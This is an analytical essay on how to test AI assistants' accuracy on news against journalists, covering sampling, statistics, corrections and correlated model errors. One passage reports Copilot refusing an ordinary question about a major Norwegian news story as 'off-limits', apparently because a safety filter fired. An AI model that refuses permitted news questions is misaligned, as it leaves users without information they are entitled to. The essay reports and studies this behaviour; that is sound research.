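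Human scores depend on who takes the test, even when everyone can search the web. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives human scores for a set of 198 very hard science questions. Experts with PhDs got 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. A specialist correspondent and a general reporter might differ nearly as much on questions about central banking.

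### Setting the questions

The organisers should begin by publishing their plan, including which journalists will take part, what will count as an error and how they will calculate the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI developers to state which test results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they registered their criteria beforehand. The plan for a news test should similarly state which result would count against the assistant.

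The questions should come from a log of what people actually typed. The EBU also used real searches, but it favoured widely covered topics, which excluded stories that few outlets had reported. Those stories are probably harder for everyone. A random draw from the log is better for a comparison with journalists. Common questions should have a higher chance of selection, and the organisers should count different wordings of a question as one question. Otherwise, rewordings of the same question about an earthquake could fill half the test.

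Real questions often contain mistakes, and the organisers should leave those in. They need a rule for marking the answers, because spotting a mistake and answering well are different skills. When Suzgun's team slipped false details into questions, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, as Stanford HAI reports. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70% correctly. The organisers could reasonably mark an answer wrong if it repeats the false detail as true, and fully right only if it corrects the detail and supplies the fact the person wanted.

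Someone also has to check that each question has an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) had to revise ambiguous and erroneous questions in its test of factual knowledge. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests AI models with web search on recent news, compares results on human-verified questions with results on a larger set that includes unverified ones. Six models ranked in the same order on both sets, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% on the verified set and 65.6% on the larger set. Unverified questions therefore seem good enough for ranking AI models, but they are riskier for comparing AI models with people, because a badly worded question may mislead a journalist and an assistant in different ways.

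### Collecting the answers

Forty questions a day for twenty days would give 800 questions. Spreading them out mainly prevents one big story from dominating the test. In the Stanford audit, each model's accuracy varied by only one to three percentage points from day to day, about what chance would produce with 150 questions a day. The number of different stories therefore probably matters more than the number of days.

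Journalists and assistants must answer at the same time, matched to the hour if a story is still developing, because a death toll can change within hours. Suzgun and colleagues put the date in each question and ran all six models in parallel. Matching times takes more planning with people, since a journalist may need ten minutes and an assistant needs a few seconds. The organisers could ask the assistant halfway through the journalist's ten minutes, then have the judges check both answers against the facts as they stood at that moment.

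The assistant should run on its default settings, in a new chat for each question, and get one attempt. The organisers should send the questions from the country where the readers live, and save the assistant's text, its links and any version name the company displays. Stanford HAI notes that all the audit's queries came from servers in the United States, which may have skewed answers about non-English news towards English-language sources.

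The journalists, chosen to match the purpose of the test, should work in a supervised room with access to the web but not to chatbots. The organisers should decide in advance whether the journalists may read the AI summaries in search results. The journalists and the AI assistants should get the same instructions, perhaps to write one plain paragraph of up to 100 words, with permission to say "I don't know".

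Even minor rules about failed attempts can favour one side. When a chatbot's answer was in an unusable format, Suzgun and colleagues tried again up to three times before marking it wrong. A journalist who leaves part of the form blank should get as many reminders as the chatbot gets retries.

### Marking and publishing

An organiser who isn't judging removes the labels, gives each answer a code number and splits it into claims under a rule fixed beforehand. Two judges then check every claim against a shared file of evidence. For the main result, each answer ends up in one of four groups:

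- right
- partly right, for example because it gives the correct name but not the date
- wrong, meaning that it contains at least one significant factual error
- declined

The organisers should also report errors per 100 claims, by severity.

They should then publish the questions, the answers, the evidence and every verdict. Most news questions will soon be out of date, which weakens a common reason for keeping test questions secret, that AI companies could train models on them. Secrecy may also matter less than people expect. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions in its knowledge test differed by only 0.2 points.

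### When the answer is "I don't know"

AI assistants rarely refuse to answer questions about the news. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%) in the EBU's study, compared with 3% in the BBC's first audit. Not every refusal reflects a lack of knowledge. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits". The case was among the biggest stories in Norway that year, and the EBU thinks the subject may have triggered a safety filter.

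The EBU left refusals out of the 2,709 answers it analysed. There were so few refusals that this hardly affected the results. But if journalists declined one question in ten, leaving those questions out would hide the largest difference between journalists and AI assistants.

Tests of factual knowledge show how large such differences can be. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. It is defined as

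wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined),

so it leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the full answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. If GPT-6.2 Astra knows two-thirds of the answers, a rate of 59% means that it gets about 20% of all questions wrong.

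The published scores allow a fuller calculation for three of these models. The last column counts only answers that were fully right or wrong, because the firm doesn't publish the number of partly right ones here.

| Model | "Hallucination rate" | Right, per question | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
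| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Claude gave more right answers than either Gemini model, but also nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A reader who checks every answer might prefer Claude, but Argon would be safer for someone who doesn't check. The questions test recall in fields such as law, health and software, so we can't use these figures to predict how often the same models would guess about news when they can search the web.

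A comparison with journalists needs both of the last two columns. Errors per question asked show how much false information a person would receive over a month of asking questions, while errors per answer given show how much to trust each answer.

Errors per answer can still mislead, because people tend to decline the hard questions. The journalists' rate then covers an easier set of questions than the assistant's. Reporting a third error rate, for only the questions that both answered, removes this advantage.

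Both sides also need to know how the organisers will score a blank. Journalists who think it counts the same as a wrong answer will guess. Artificial Analysis uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining, so a blind guess scores worse on average than a blank. If officials have given no cause for a fire, judges should mark "nobody knows yet" as a right answer, not as declining.

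### What a non-inferiority test does

An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups. In a small study it will usually find none, even when the difference is large, and people often conclude that the groups are the same. A company could therefore make its assistant look as good as journalists by testing it on twenty questions.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the assistant. The organisers first choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the most that the assistant's error rate can exceed the journalists' and still count as no worse. The test assumes that the assistant exceeds this margin unless the data give strong evidence against it. The organisers calculate a 95% interval for the assistant's error rate minus the journalists', and the assistant passes if the whole interval lies below the margin.

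Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and both sides really make errors in 15% of answers. The organisers want an assistant that is exactly 5 points worse to pass no more than 2.5% of the time, and one that is equally good to pass 80% of the time. The number of independent answers they need from each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² ≈ 800.

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a bad assistant, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing a good one. The number depends heavily on the assumptions.

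| Margin | True error rate, journalists | True error rate, assistant | Answers needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 15% | 200 |
| 5 points | 15% | 15% | 800 |
| 2 points | 15% | 15% | 5,000 |
| 5 points | 30% | 30% | 1,320 |
| 5 points | 15% | 13% | 390 |
| 5 points | 15% | 17% | 2,340 |

In the last row, the assistant is two points worse, which is within the margin, so it should pass. But a study with 800 answers per side would usually fail it.

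The size of the margin should be justified. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" in a sentence is singular, plural or generic, set a two-point margin in advance because smaller differences would not matter in practice for that work. For news, a five-point margin allows one extra wrong answer in every twenty questions. With journalists' error rate at 15%, the assistant could make a third more errors than they do. If their rate were 5%, it could make twice as many, so a margin that sounds strict can be generous when people are very accurate.

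The amount of work is probably the main reason nobody has run this test. If two judges each marked 800 answers from journalists and 800 from AI assistants, they would need 3,200 hours in total, or roughly two years' work for one person. That assumes one hour per answer, which is less than the EBU's journalists sometimes needed. Short answers and a shared file of evidence would reduce the time, but this would still be a project for a large broadcaster or a research council.

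### Why 2,709 answers can count as 500

The calculation above needs independent answers, and answers to the same question aren't independent. If a question is hard, most answers to it will have problems, so the tenth answer adds less information than the first did. Statisticians measure this with the within-question correlation, ρ, which is 0 when answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 when they are all right or all wrong together. With N answers in total and m answers to each question, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

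N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The EBU collected 2,709 answers to 30 questions, or about 90 per question. If ρ is 0.05, the denominator is about 5.5, and the 2,709 answers are worth about 500 independent ones. For an error rate of 15%, the sampling margin would then be about three percentage points either way, whereas treating all 2,709 answers as independent would give 1.3.

The 0.05 is an assumption, but the EBU's figures make it plausible. The EBU published the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing for the six best and six worst questions, and these shares ranged from 9% to 48%. If the other 18 questions fall between those two groups, ρ is about 0.05. For a single assistant, ρ could be much higher, since the EBU's figures mix four assistants and 14 languages. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give simplified answers to people who mention a disability,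 measured a correlation of 0.45 on a different kind of score. With that value, the EBU's 2,709 answers would count as only 66 independent answers.

Collecting more answers can't make up for having too few questions, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed the number of questions divided by ρ. With the EBU's 30 questions and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 600, so the test could never reach 800.

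| Different questions | Answers to each, per side | Total answers per side |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 800 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 76 | 3,800 |
| 30 | No number is enough | – |

This table is somewhat pessimistic for a comparison, because when both sides answer the same questions, a hard question raises both error rates and that effect partly cancels out in the difference. The benefit depends on whether journalists and assistants tend to get the same questions wrong, which the organisers won't know until they have run the test.

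Other studies show how far apart the two counts can be. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 volunteers each rated ten models' answers to 62 questions. That makes 29,140 ratings, but the evidence about each model is only as large as 62 questions, as the paper notes when it compares the models. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a way of making AI agents follow rules, reports a non-inferiority test with 90 paired runs that covered only 15 tasks. Four of the six versions failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. Of two versions with the same AI model, one rose by 0.133 and the other fell by 0.133, and the paper rightly concludes that 15 tasks were too few to show anything.

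Answers also cluster by journalist, because a careless journalist will make mistakes on many questions. If 40 journalists each answered 20 questions, and answers by the same journalist had a correlation of 0.05, their 800 answers would be equivalent to about 410 independent answers. If 80 journalists each answered 10 questions, the equivalent would be about 550. So it is better to recruit many journalists for an hour or two than a few for a week.

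The usual way to allow for clusters is to resample them whole. A computer draws questions at random from the test, with repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times (5,000 in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*), and the spread of the results gives the interval. With few questions, even adjusted intervals can be too narrow. *Position* (2025), a paper on small AI evaluations, compared several methods on simulated clusters and found that only a Bayesian method designed for clustered data was reliable at every sample size.

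### A specimen result

In this invented test, 80 journalists answered ten questions each, and one assistant answered the same 800 questions. To keep the example simple, every answer was either right or wrong.

| | Journalists | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 800 | 800 |
| Declined | 80 | 4 |
| Right | 612 | 676 |
| Wrong | 108 | 120 |
| Errors per question | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Errors per answer given | 15.0% | 15.1% |

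The assistant's error rate per answer given is 0.1 points higher than the journalists', with a 95% interval from 3.9 points lower to 4.0 points higher. It passes on this measure because the upper end of the interval is below the 5-point margin. Its error rate per question is 1.5 points higher, with an interval from 2.3 points lower to 5.3 points higher, so it fails on that measure. Both intervals assume a correlation of 0.05 between answers by the same journalist. If the organisers had treated all the answers as independent, the upper end of the second interval would have been 4.9 points, and the assistant would have passed on both measures.

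The organisers must therefore have chosen one of the two measures as the main one before seeing the data. If they chose errors per answer, they can say that this assistant was wrong at most about four points more often than these journalists on questions of this kind, under the same conditions. If they chose errors per question, they can say only that the test failed to rule out an excess of more than five points. That would not prove the assistant is worse, since the same interval includes it being two points better.

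Neither result would justify the headline "AI as accurate as journalists". The journalists had ten minutes and no editor, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy of published articles. It covers only one version of one assistant, in one language, over one month. Readers would also need the counts by severity to tell whether the assistant's 120 errors were worse than the journalists' 108.

The assistant gave 64 more right answers than the journalists and 12 more wrong ones. On these numbers, the assistant is the better choice for anyone who thinks one wrong answer does less harm than about five right answers do good; otherwise, the journalists are.

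Suppose 30 of the assistant's errors came from the 80 questions that journalists declined. It would then have made 90 errors on the other 720, compared with the journalists' 108. The assistant would be slightly more accurate on questions both answered, but the journalists would be much better at recognising when not to answer. An editor could respond, for example, by sending the assistant's answers on breaking stories to a person first, though she would need a way to spot such questions in advance.

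### What can spoil the test

Most of the likely failures leave traces in the data, provided that the organisers record when each answer arrived and who wrote it.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Journalists secretly use a chatbot | Very fast answers, or the same unusual mistakes as the assistant |
| Journalists get tired or bored | More errors and less time per question towards the end of a session |
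| The company updates the assistant midway | A sudden change in length, style or error rate on one date |
| The assistant answers without searching | No links, and facts that were true months earlier |
| The two sides answer at different times | "Errors" that match what was known a few hours before or after |
| The question or the evidence is faulty | Both sides independently give the same "wrong" answer |
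| A few questions decide the result | The result flips when the organisers remove one story |
| Answers go missing from one side | Unequal totals, with no reasons given |
| The organisers choose the margin afterwards | No dated plan, and an odd margin just above the end of the interval |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Journalists and assistants may make the same mistake because both relied on the same faulty news report. The organisers should check for such a report before accusing anyone of cheating or throwing out the question. They should also make these decisions without knowing which side would benefit.

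Missing answers are easier to deal with. The EBU planned for 2,760 answers but analysed 2,709 because of refusals, technical failures and absent judges. At worst, the missing 51 could have moved its 45% figure by about a point. But in a comparison with a five-point margin, losing 10% of the answers from one side could decide the result. The organisers should therefore also publish the lowest and highest results possible given the missing answers.

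A pilot with 50 questions would expose many of these problems cheaply. It would also give a first estimate of the error rate, accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way. If the estimate is 30% instead of 15%, the organisers will know that 800 answers per side are probably too few and can find more journalists or accept a wider margin before the real test begins.

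## Corrections and how long errors last

If a newspaper and an AI assistant make equally many mistakes but only the newspaper corrects them, the newspaper's readers should end up better informed. The EBU makes this argument in the conclusion of its audit. It concedes that media organisations also make mistakes, but says they have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct those errors" and that AI assistants should be as accountable. The EBU doesn't say in the conclusion how often these processes work.

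Scott Maier measured this for American newspapers. Corrections were so rare that they made almost no difference to the error rate.

### Twenty-three corrections in 1,220 stories

Maier searched ten of the dailies in his accuracy survey for corrections of the 2,615 factual errors that sources had reported in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, according to Slate.

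Only 130 of the sources, about 11%, said they had told the newspaper about the errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that many of the rest thought the error too trivial to correct, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared reprisals from the paper.

Complaining made little difference. The papers corrected four of the 130 stories whose sources had complained (3.1%) and 19 of the other 1,090 (1.7%). If complaints had no effect, four or more of the 23 corrections would still go to complainants by chance about 22% of the time. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

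If E is the share of stories with an error and c is the correction rate, the share with an uncorrected error is E(1 − c). For these ten papers, corrections lowered the share from about 49.1% to 48.2%. This estimate is generous to the papers because it assumes that each correction fixed every error in its story. If the papers had corrected every story that a source complained about, the share would still have been about 43%, so a newsroom that waits for complaints will miss most of its errors.

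Some of the 1,220 stories were probably accurate. The reporters in Tillinghast's study accepted 46% of the factual complaints. If the same share of the 1,220 stories really contained errors, and all 23 corrections were to those stories, the correction rate would be about 4% instead of 2%.

The corrections that newspapers do publish often explain little. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) reports that Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. Only 30% specified when the error had happened, and very few explained how. One of Maier's ten newspapers, the *Grand Forks Herald*, printed its corrections deep inside, beside the obituaries.

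### In defence of the newsrooms

Newspapers may correct serious errors more often than minor ones. Newswatch reports that corrections seemed more likely for front-page stories, egregious errors and stories with many errors, though 23 corrections were too few to establish this. But most serious errors could still go uncorrected. If 3.4% of Maier's roughly 2,480 respondents had found serious errors, as in the Irish source survey, that would be about 84 people. Even if all 23 corrections had been to their stories, nearly three-quarters of those stories would have gone uncorrected.

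The newspapers Maier studied also differ from the public broadcasters in the EBU's audit, which usually have formal complaints procedures. In Britain, someone who thinks a BBC report is inaccurate can complain to the BBC and then to Ofcom, the media regulator. It is unclear whether these procedures lead to more corrections. Brookings' *Corrections when the news media make mistakes* calls American television's history of correcting factual errors on air "discouraging", but its examples are from the 1980s and 1990s.

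Correction rates also seem to rise when news organizations put more effort into corrections. When the American broadcaster NPR adopted a vigorous corrections policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its reporting can't have become twenty times less accurate that quickly. The *New York Times* went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nearly nine a day in 2004, and by then it was publishing a toll-free number and an email address for complaints. The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is therefore poor evidence of how accurate or careful it is. A backlog can also keep the number down temporarily. In 2009, *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them five years old.

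### Silent changes online

A website can replace a wrong sentence in minutes, so Maier's 2% may understate how many errors newsrooms fix today. In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues saved 608,723 articles from American news sites soon after publication and compared them with later versions. About 27% had changed, and on average fewer than 5% of those carried an editor's note or other explicit correction.

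These figures don't show how many errors the sites fixed. Many of the changes added news to a developing story or fixed a typo, and neither needs a correction notice. Correction notices can also be incomplete. The *New York Times* softened several negative paragraphs in an article about Elon Musk days after publishing it. A later correction notice mentioned other changes, such as a misspelled name, but not the softened paragraphs.

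Journalists call the silent removal of an error "scrubbing". Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016* quotes the press critic Craig Silverman, who considers it "in effect, a cover-up". Scrubbing helps everyone who reads the article afterwards, but not those who read the first version and have no reason to come back.

Newsrooms have an incentive to fix errors without disclosing them, because an open correction can lower readers' trust even as it makes their beliefs more accurate. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) is named after this problem. In a survey cited by the News Literacy Project, 68% of Americans thought that news organisations try to cover up mistakes, and 30% trusted them to admit mistakes.

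Silent changes also complicate a comparison with AI, because researchers who download articles a month after publication will miss errors that have since been fixed, while a saved chatbot answer keeps any errors it had. A fair study should save each article when it appears and again a month later, and ask the chatbot the same questions on both dates.

Newspaper corrections can come quickly. Haslam, Harshman and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, examined 576 corrections to 486 articles about COVID-19. The median delay was one day, and the longest was 91 days. These figures cover only errors that the newspaper corrected. If it corrected fewer than half of its errors, the median delay for all of them would be infinite, because most would never have been corrected.

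A correction that takes a day may also come too late. Guo, Kondracki and colleagues (2022) studied articles whose headlines changed after publication and tracked how people shared news on Twitter. They concluded that a headline change has to come within about ten hours to be effective.

There is little evidence on how many readers see a correction. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) found little research on corrections online, but concluded that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. The group then worked on Correx, a tool that sends corrections to people who often share news. It hoped they would share the correction as they had shared the story.

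### Repairing a chatbot's answers

People wronged by a newspaper can see what it printed. ChatGPT made a mistake about when Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation, and the BBC journalist who marked the answer judged that the mistake "would lead to an editorial complaint". But the police would normally never learn of such an error in a private answer. The person who asked doesn't get a correction either, even if ChatGPT gives a better answer the next day.

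When a chatbot garbles a broadcaster's work, the broadcaster also can't publish a correction where the chatbot's user will see it. It may still take some of the blame. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

AI companies do have one large advantage in correcting errors. If a developer fixes the cause of an error, every later answer can improve, even when people phrase the question differently, whereas a newspaper's correction repairs one article. AI companies that store conversations could also notify the people who received a wrong answer. No printed newspaper can do this, though no AI company appears to do it routinely.

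The most direct evidence on whether AI errors get corrected comes from Full Fact (2026). From February, its staff asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing a fact-check, then again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. The published list covers 33 claims that at least one model got wrong beforehand, and the models gave about 60 wrong answers on these claims. Six of those wrong answers persisted after the fact-check appeared. For example, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

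When Full Fact asked every model again about every claim, about 90% of the wrong answers went away. This figure isn't comparable to the newspapers' 2%, because Maier counted public corrections, while a chatbot changes its answer without a public notice, which is the equivalent of scrubbing. The improved answers also often cited Full Fact's own articles, so people had already found the error, researched it and published the right answer where the models could read it. Most mistakes in chatbot answers won't be researched and corrected in this way.

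A new answer can also introduce new errors. Grok first attributed to Zohran Mamdani an invented remark that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check, its answer omitted the remark but included the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

One right answer is weak evidence that an error has been repaired. In Full Fact's daily tests, some chatbots gave materially different answers on different days, and one abandoned a coherent answer. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one time in five, independently each time, will give ten right answers in a row about 11% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only at 14 in a row. Testers should repeat the question over several days and in different wordings before they call an error repaired.

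Most documented responses from developers are replies to journalists. OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously. It also said that the test had used a developer channel rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and links to social media posts rather than the original images and videos. X didn't reply. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own later tests on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so Google's tests can't show how Gemini would have answered on the website on the first day.

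Tech.co's *Study* reports that Apple promised better labelling of its AI news summaries after complaints about their accuracy. A label may make readers more careful, but it doesn't show which summary was wrong. Chatbots commonly have a button for reporting a bad answer, but companies don't seem to publish a list of confirmed errors with the date they fixed each one. The EBU's members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, and the EBU asks developers to publish results regularly by language and market. These would show whether error rates are falling, but a corrections list would be more useful to someone who had already received a wrong answer.

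### What to report beside the error rate

A comparison of news sources should report five more figures. In this table, an error counts as repaired when it stops appearing, whether or not anyone admits the error.

| Measure | News organisation | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | Errors the newsroom already knew about, out of those auditors find | Errors the company already knew about, out of those auditors find |
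| Correction rate | Flawed stories with a public correction | Flawed answers with a public notice |
| Time to repair | Share of errors gone after a day, a week and a month | The same, checked by repeated questions |
| Affected readers reached | People who read the error and later saw the correction | People who received the error and later heard about it |
| Recurrence | Repaired errors that return in later stories or archive copies | Repaired errors that return in later answers |

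Failing to find errors and failing to correct them are separate problems with different remedies. A newsroom that knows about 10% of its errors and corrects nearly all of those needs more checking, while one that knows about most of its errors and corrects few needs editors who are more willing to make corrections.

To test how well complaints get errors corrected, researchers could take 200 confirmed errors by a newspaper and 200 by an AI assistant, report a random half of each through the channel open to ordinary readers, and check all 400 after a day, a week and a month. The unreported half would show how many errors disappear without a complaint. Maier's comparison couldn't show this cleanly because his sources chose whether to complain, and those with the worst errors may have been more likely to. After the last check, the researchers should report the remaining errors too.

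The readers who matter most for a correction are those who saw the error before the repair. Suppose B people received it by then, a share s of them later learns of the correction, and A people read or ask afterwards, of whom a share r still gets the error. The number left with the wrong information is

B(1 − s) + Ar.

In an invented example, 10,000 people read an online article with a wrong death toll. Half arrive in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. The newspaper corrects the article after 24 hours, and 5% of those who saw the old figure see the correction. Another 10,000 people ask a chatbot for the same death toll, 200 a day for 50 days. It gives the wrong figure in every answer for the first ten days, until the company repairs it, and in 4% of answers after that.

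| | Article | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Received the error before the repair | 9,375 | 2,000 |
| Of those, later told | 469 | 0 |
| Received the error after the repair | 0 | 320 |
| Left with the wrong figure | 8,906 | 2,320 |

The newspaper fixed its error ten times faster and told some of its readers about the correction, but it left almost four times as many people misinformed as the chatbot did. Most of its readers saw the article before it was corrected. Correcting it after six hours would have cut the number of people left misinformed to 4,750. The chatbot would have left as many people misinformed as the article did only if its repair had taken about 44 days.

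This depends on when people ask. If the chatbot's users had arrived as early as the article's readers, as they might for breaking news, all 10,000 would have received the wrong figure before the repair on day ten.

The example also favors the newspaper because it assumes that the newspaper corrected the article at all. If newspapers corrected only 2% of such articles, each after 24 hours, on average about 9,978 of every 10,000 readers would be left with the error.

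## Reach, repetition and shared errors

Two news sources with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm if one has far more readers. The number of times people read a flawed text is

error rate × number of texts × readers per text.

A chatbot writes many more texts than a newspaper prints, but each usually has only one reader. Suppose a newspaper prints 50 stories a day, half of them contain an error, and 2,000 people read each story. Suppose also that a chatbot answers a million news questions a day and makes an error in 5% of its answers. In both cases, readers see a text with an error 50,000 times a day, although the chatbot's error rate is a tenth of the newspaper's.

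### How many wrong answers people read

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across the countries surveyed said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news isn't rising in the UK or the US.

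These figures are counts of people, and AI companies don't seem to publish how many news questions their chatbots answer. If ten million people each asked five news questions a week, the EBU's 20% rate for significant accuracy problems would mean ten million answers with such problems each week. The EBU's 45% rate for significant issues of any kind would mean 22.5 million answers with such issues.

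This calculation should also weight each chatbot's error rate by how many people use it. Suzgun and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, was the least accurate of the leading ones in their test. GPT-5 got 15% of questions wrong, while the other four leading models averaged about 6%. A simple average of the five is 8%, but if ChatGPT had 70% of users and the others shared the rest, the average user would face an error rate of about 12%.

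Journalists have published estimates of how many wrong answers Google gives in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. All start from Oumi's finding that about nine in ten overviews were accurate and from Google's five trillion searches a year. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, gives "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour. TechSpot gives more than 57 million an hour, while Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion a year, less than half TechSpot's rate. Different assumptions would explain the gap.

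| Assumption | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every search shows an Overview, 10% are wrong | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Every search shows an Overview, 9% are wrong | 450 billion | 51 million |
| Half of searches show an Overview, 9% are wrong | 225 billion | 26 million |

Even the lowest total could be far too high. Oumi measured the error rate on a set of factual questions, but many real searches are for a shop's website or a weather forecast. Google makes a similar objection. The totals are also a poor guide to errors about news, because Google switches Overviews off for some news searches, particularly those about breaking stories.

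### One mistake for everyone

Totals like these are the same whether a million people each make a different mistake or one mistake is repeated a million times. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. In one case, each gets an answer from a different writer, and each writer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the other, they all ask one AI model, which is wrong on 5% of questions and gives everyone the same answer.

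| For one question | 1,000 writers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false answers | 50 | 50 |
| Typical result | Between 36 and 64 false answers | None (95% of the time) or 1,000 (5%) |
| Chance that most readers are misled | Practically zero | 5% |
| Chance that a misled reader's friend got the right answer | 95% | 0% |

Over 100 such questions, the writers and the model each produce 5,000 false answers on average. The writers' total will usually be within about 140 of that, while the model's could easily be 1,000 or 10,000.

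If each misled person suffers the same harm however many others are misled, the larger spread doesn't change the average harm. But it matters when people's actions combine. Fifty people misled about when voter registration closes will rarely change an election result, but 1,000 might.

The last row of the table matters because people often discover a mistake when somebody contradicts them. Readers could also catch a model's mistake by opening its sources, but in the Reuters Institute's survey, fewer than half of people who use chatbots for news said they often or always do.

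A shared mistake is at least easier to find. One test of the model can reveal an error that affects all 1,000 readers, but finding every error by the writers would mean checking 1,000 texts. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if all employers use one algorithm than if each uses its own. They think the better objection to a single algorithm is that it loses the "wisdom of crowds". In the example, a reader who consulted five of the writers and sided with the majority would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, but asking the model five times would leave her error rate at 5%.

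Real models don't give everyone exactly the same answer. The Star notes that Google can answer a query correctly once and wrongly seconds later. But models can also be very repetitive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level multiple-choice question fifty times. On average, it gave its most common answer to a question 89% of the time. When it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. On competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number up to 999, it gave its most common answer only 46% of the time. Answers to news questions, which rarely come with options, may therefore vary more than the 89% suggests.

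### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Checking a chatbot's answer with a second chatbot helps only if the two make different mistakes. On multiple-choice tests, models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

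Shared errors also limit what a reader gains by polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions and got about 75% right on average. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 84% of the time, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

But some of this agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from how the models were built. Most models will get a hard question wrong, just as most people would. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines two large datasets, including the one with 71 models. Much of the excess agreement in them disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, and some correlations became slightly negative.

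This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had to infer which questions were hard from how many models got them wrong. A blind spot that every model shares would therefore make a question look hard. OpenAI's models barely seemed correlated until they added other companies' models to the analysis. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide some evidence for real blind spots. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula used earlier for repeated answers to one question, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

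Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain this correlation. Hossain and colleagues used five weaker models to estimate how hard each item was, and adjusting for that hardly changed the average correlation among six leading models. But an item can be easy for weak models and hard for strong ones. Some of the answer key may also be wrong, in which case accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same items.

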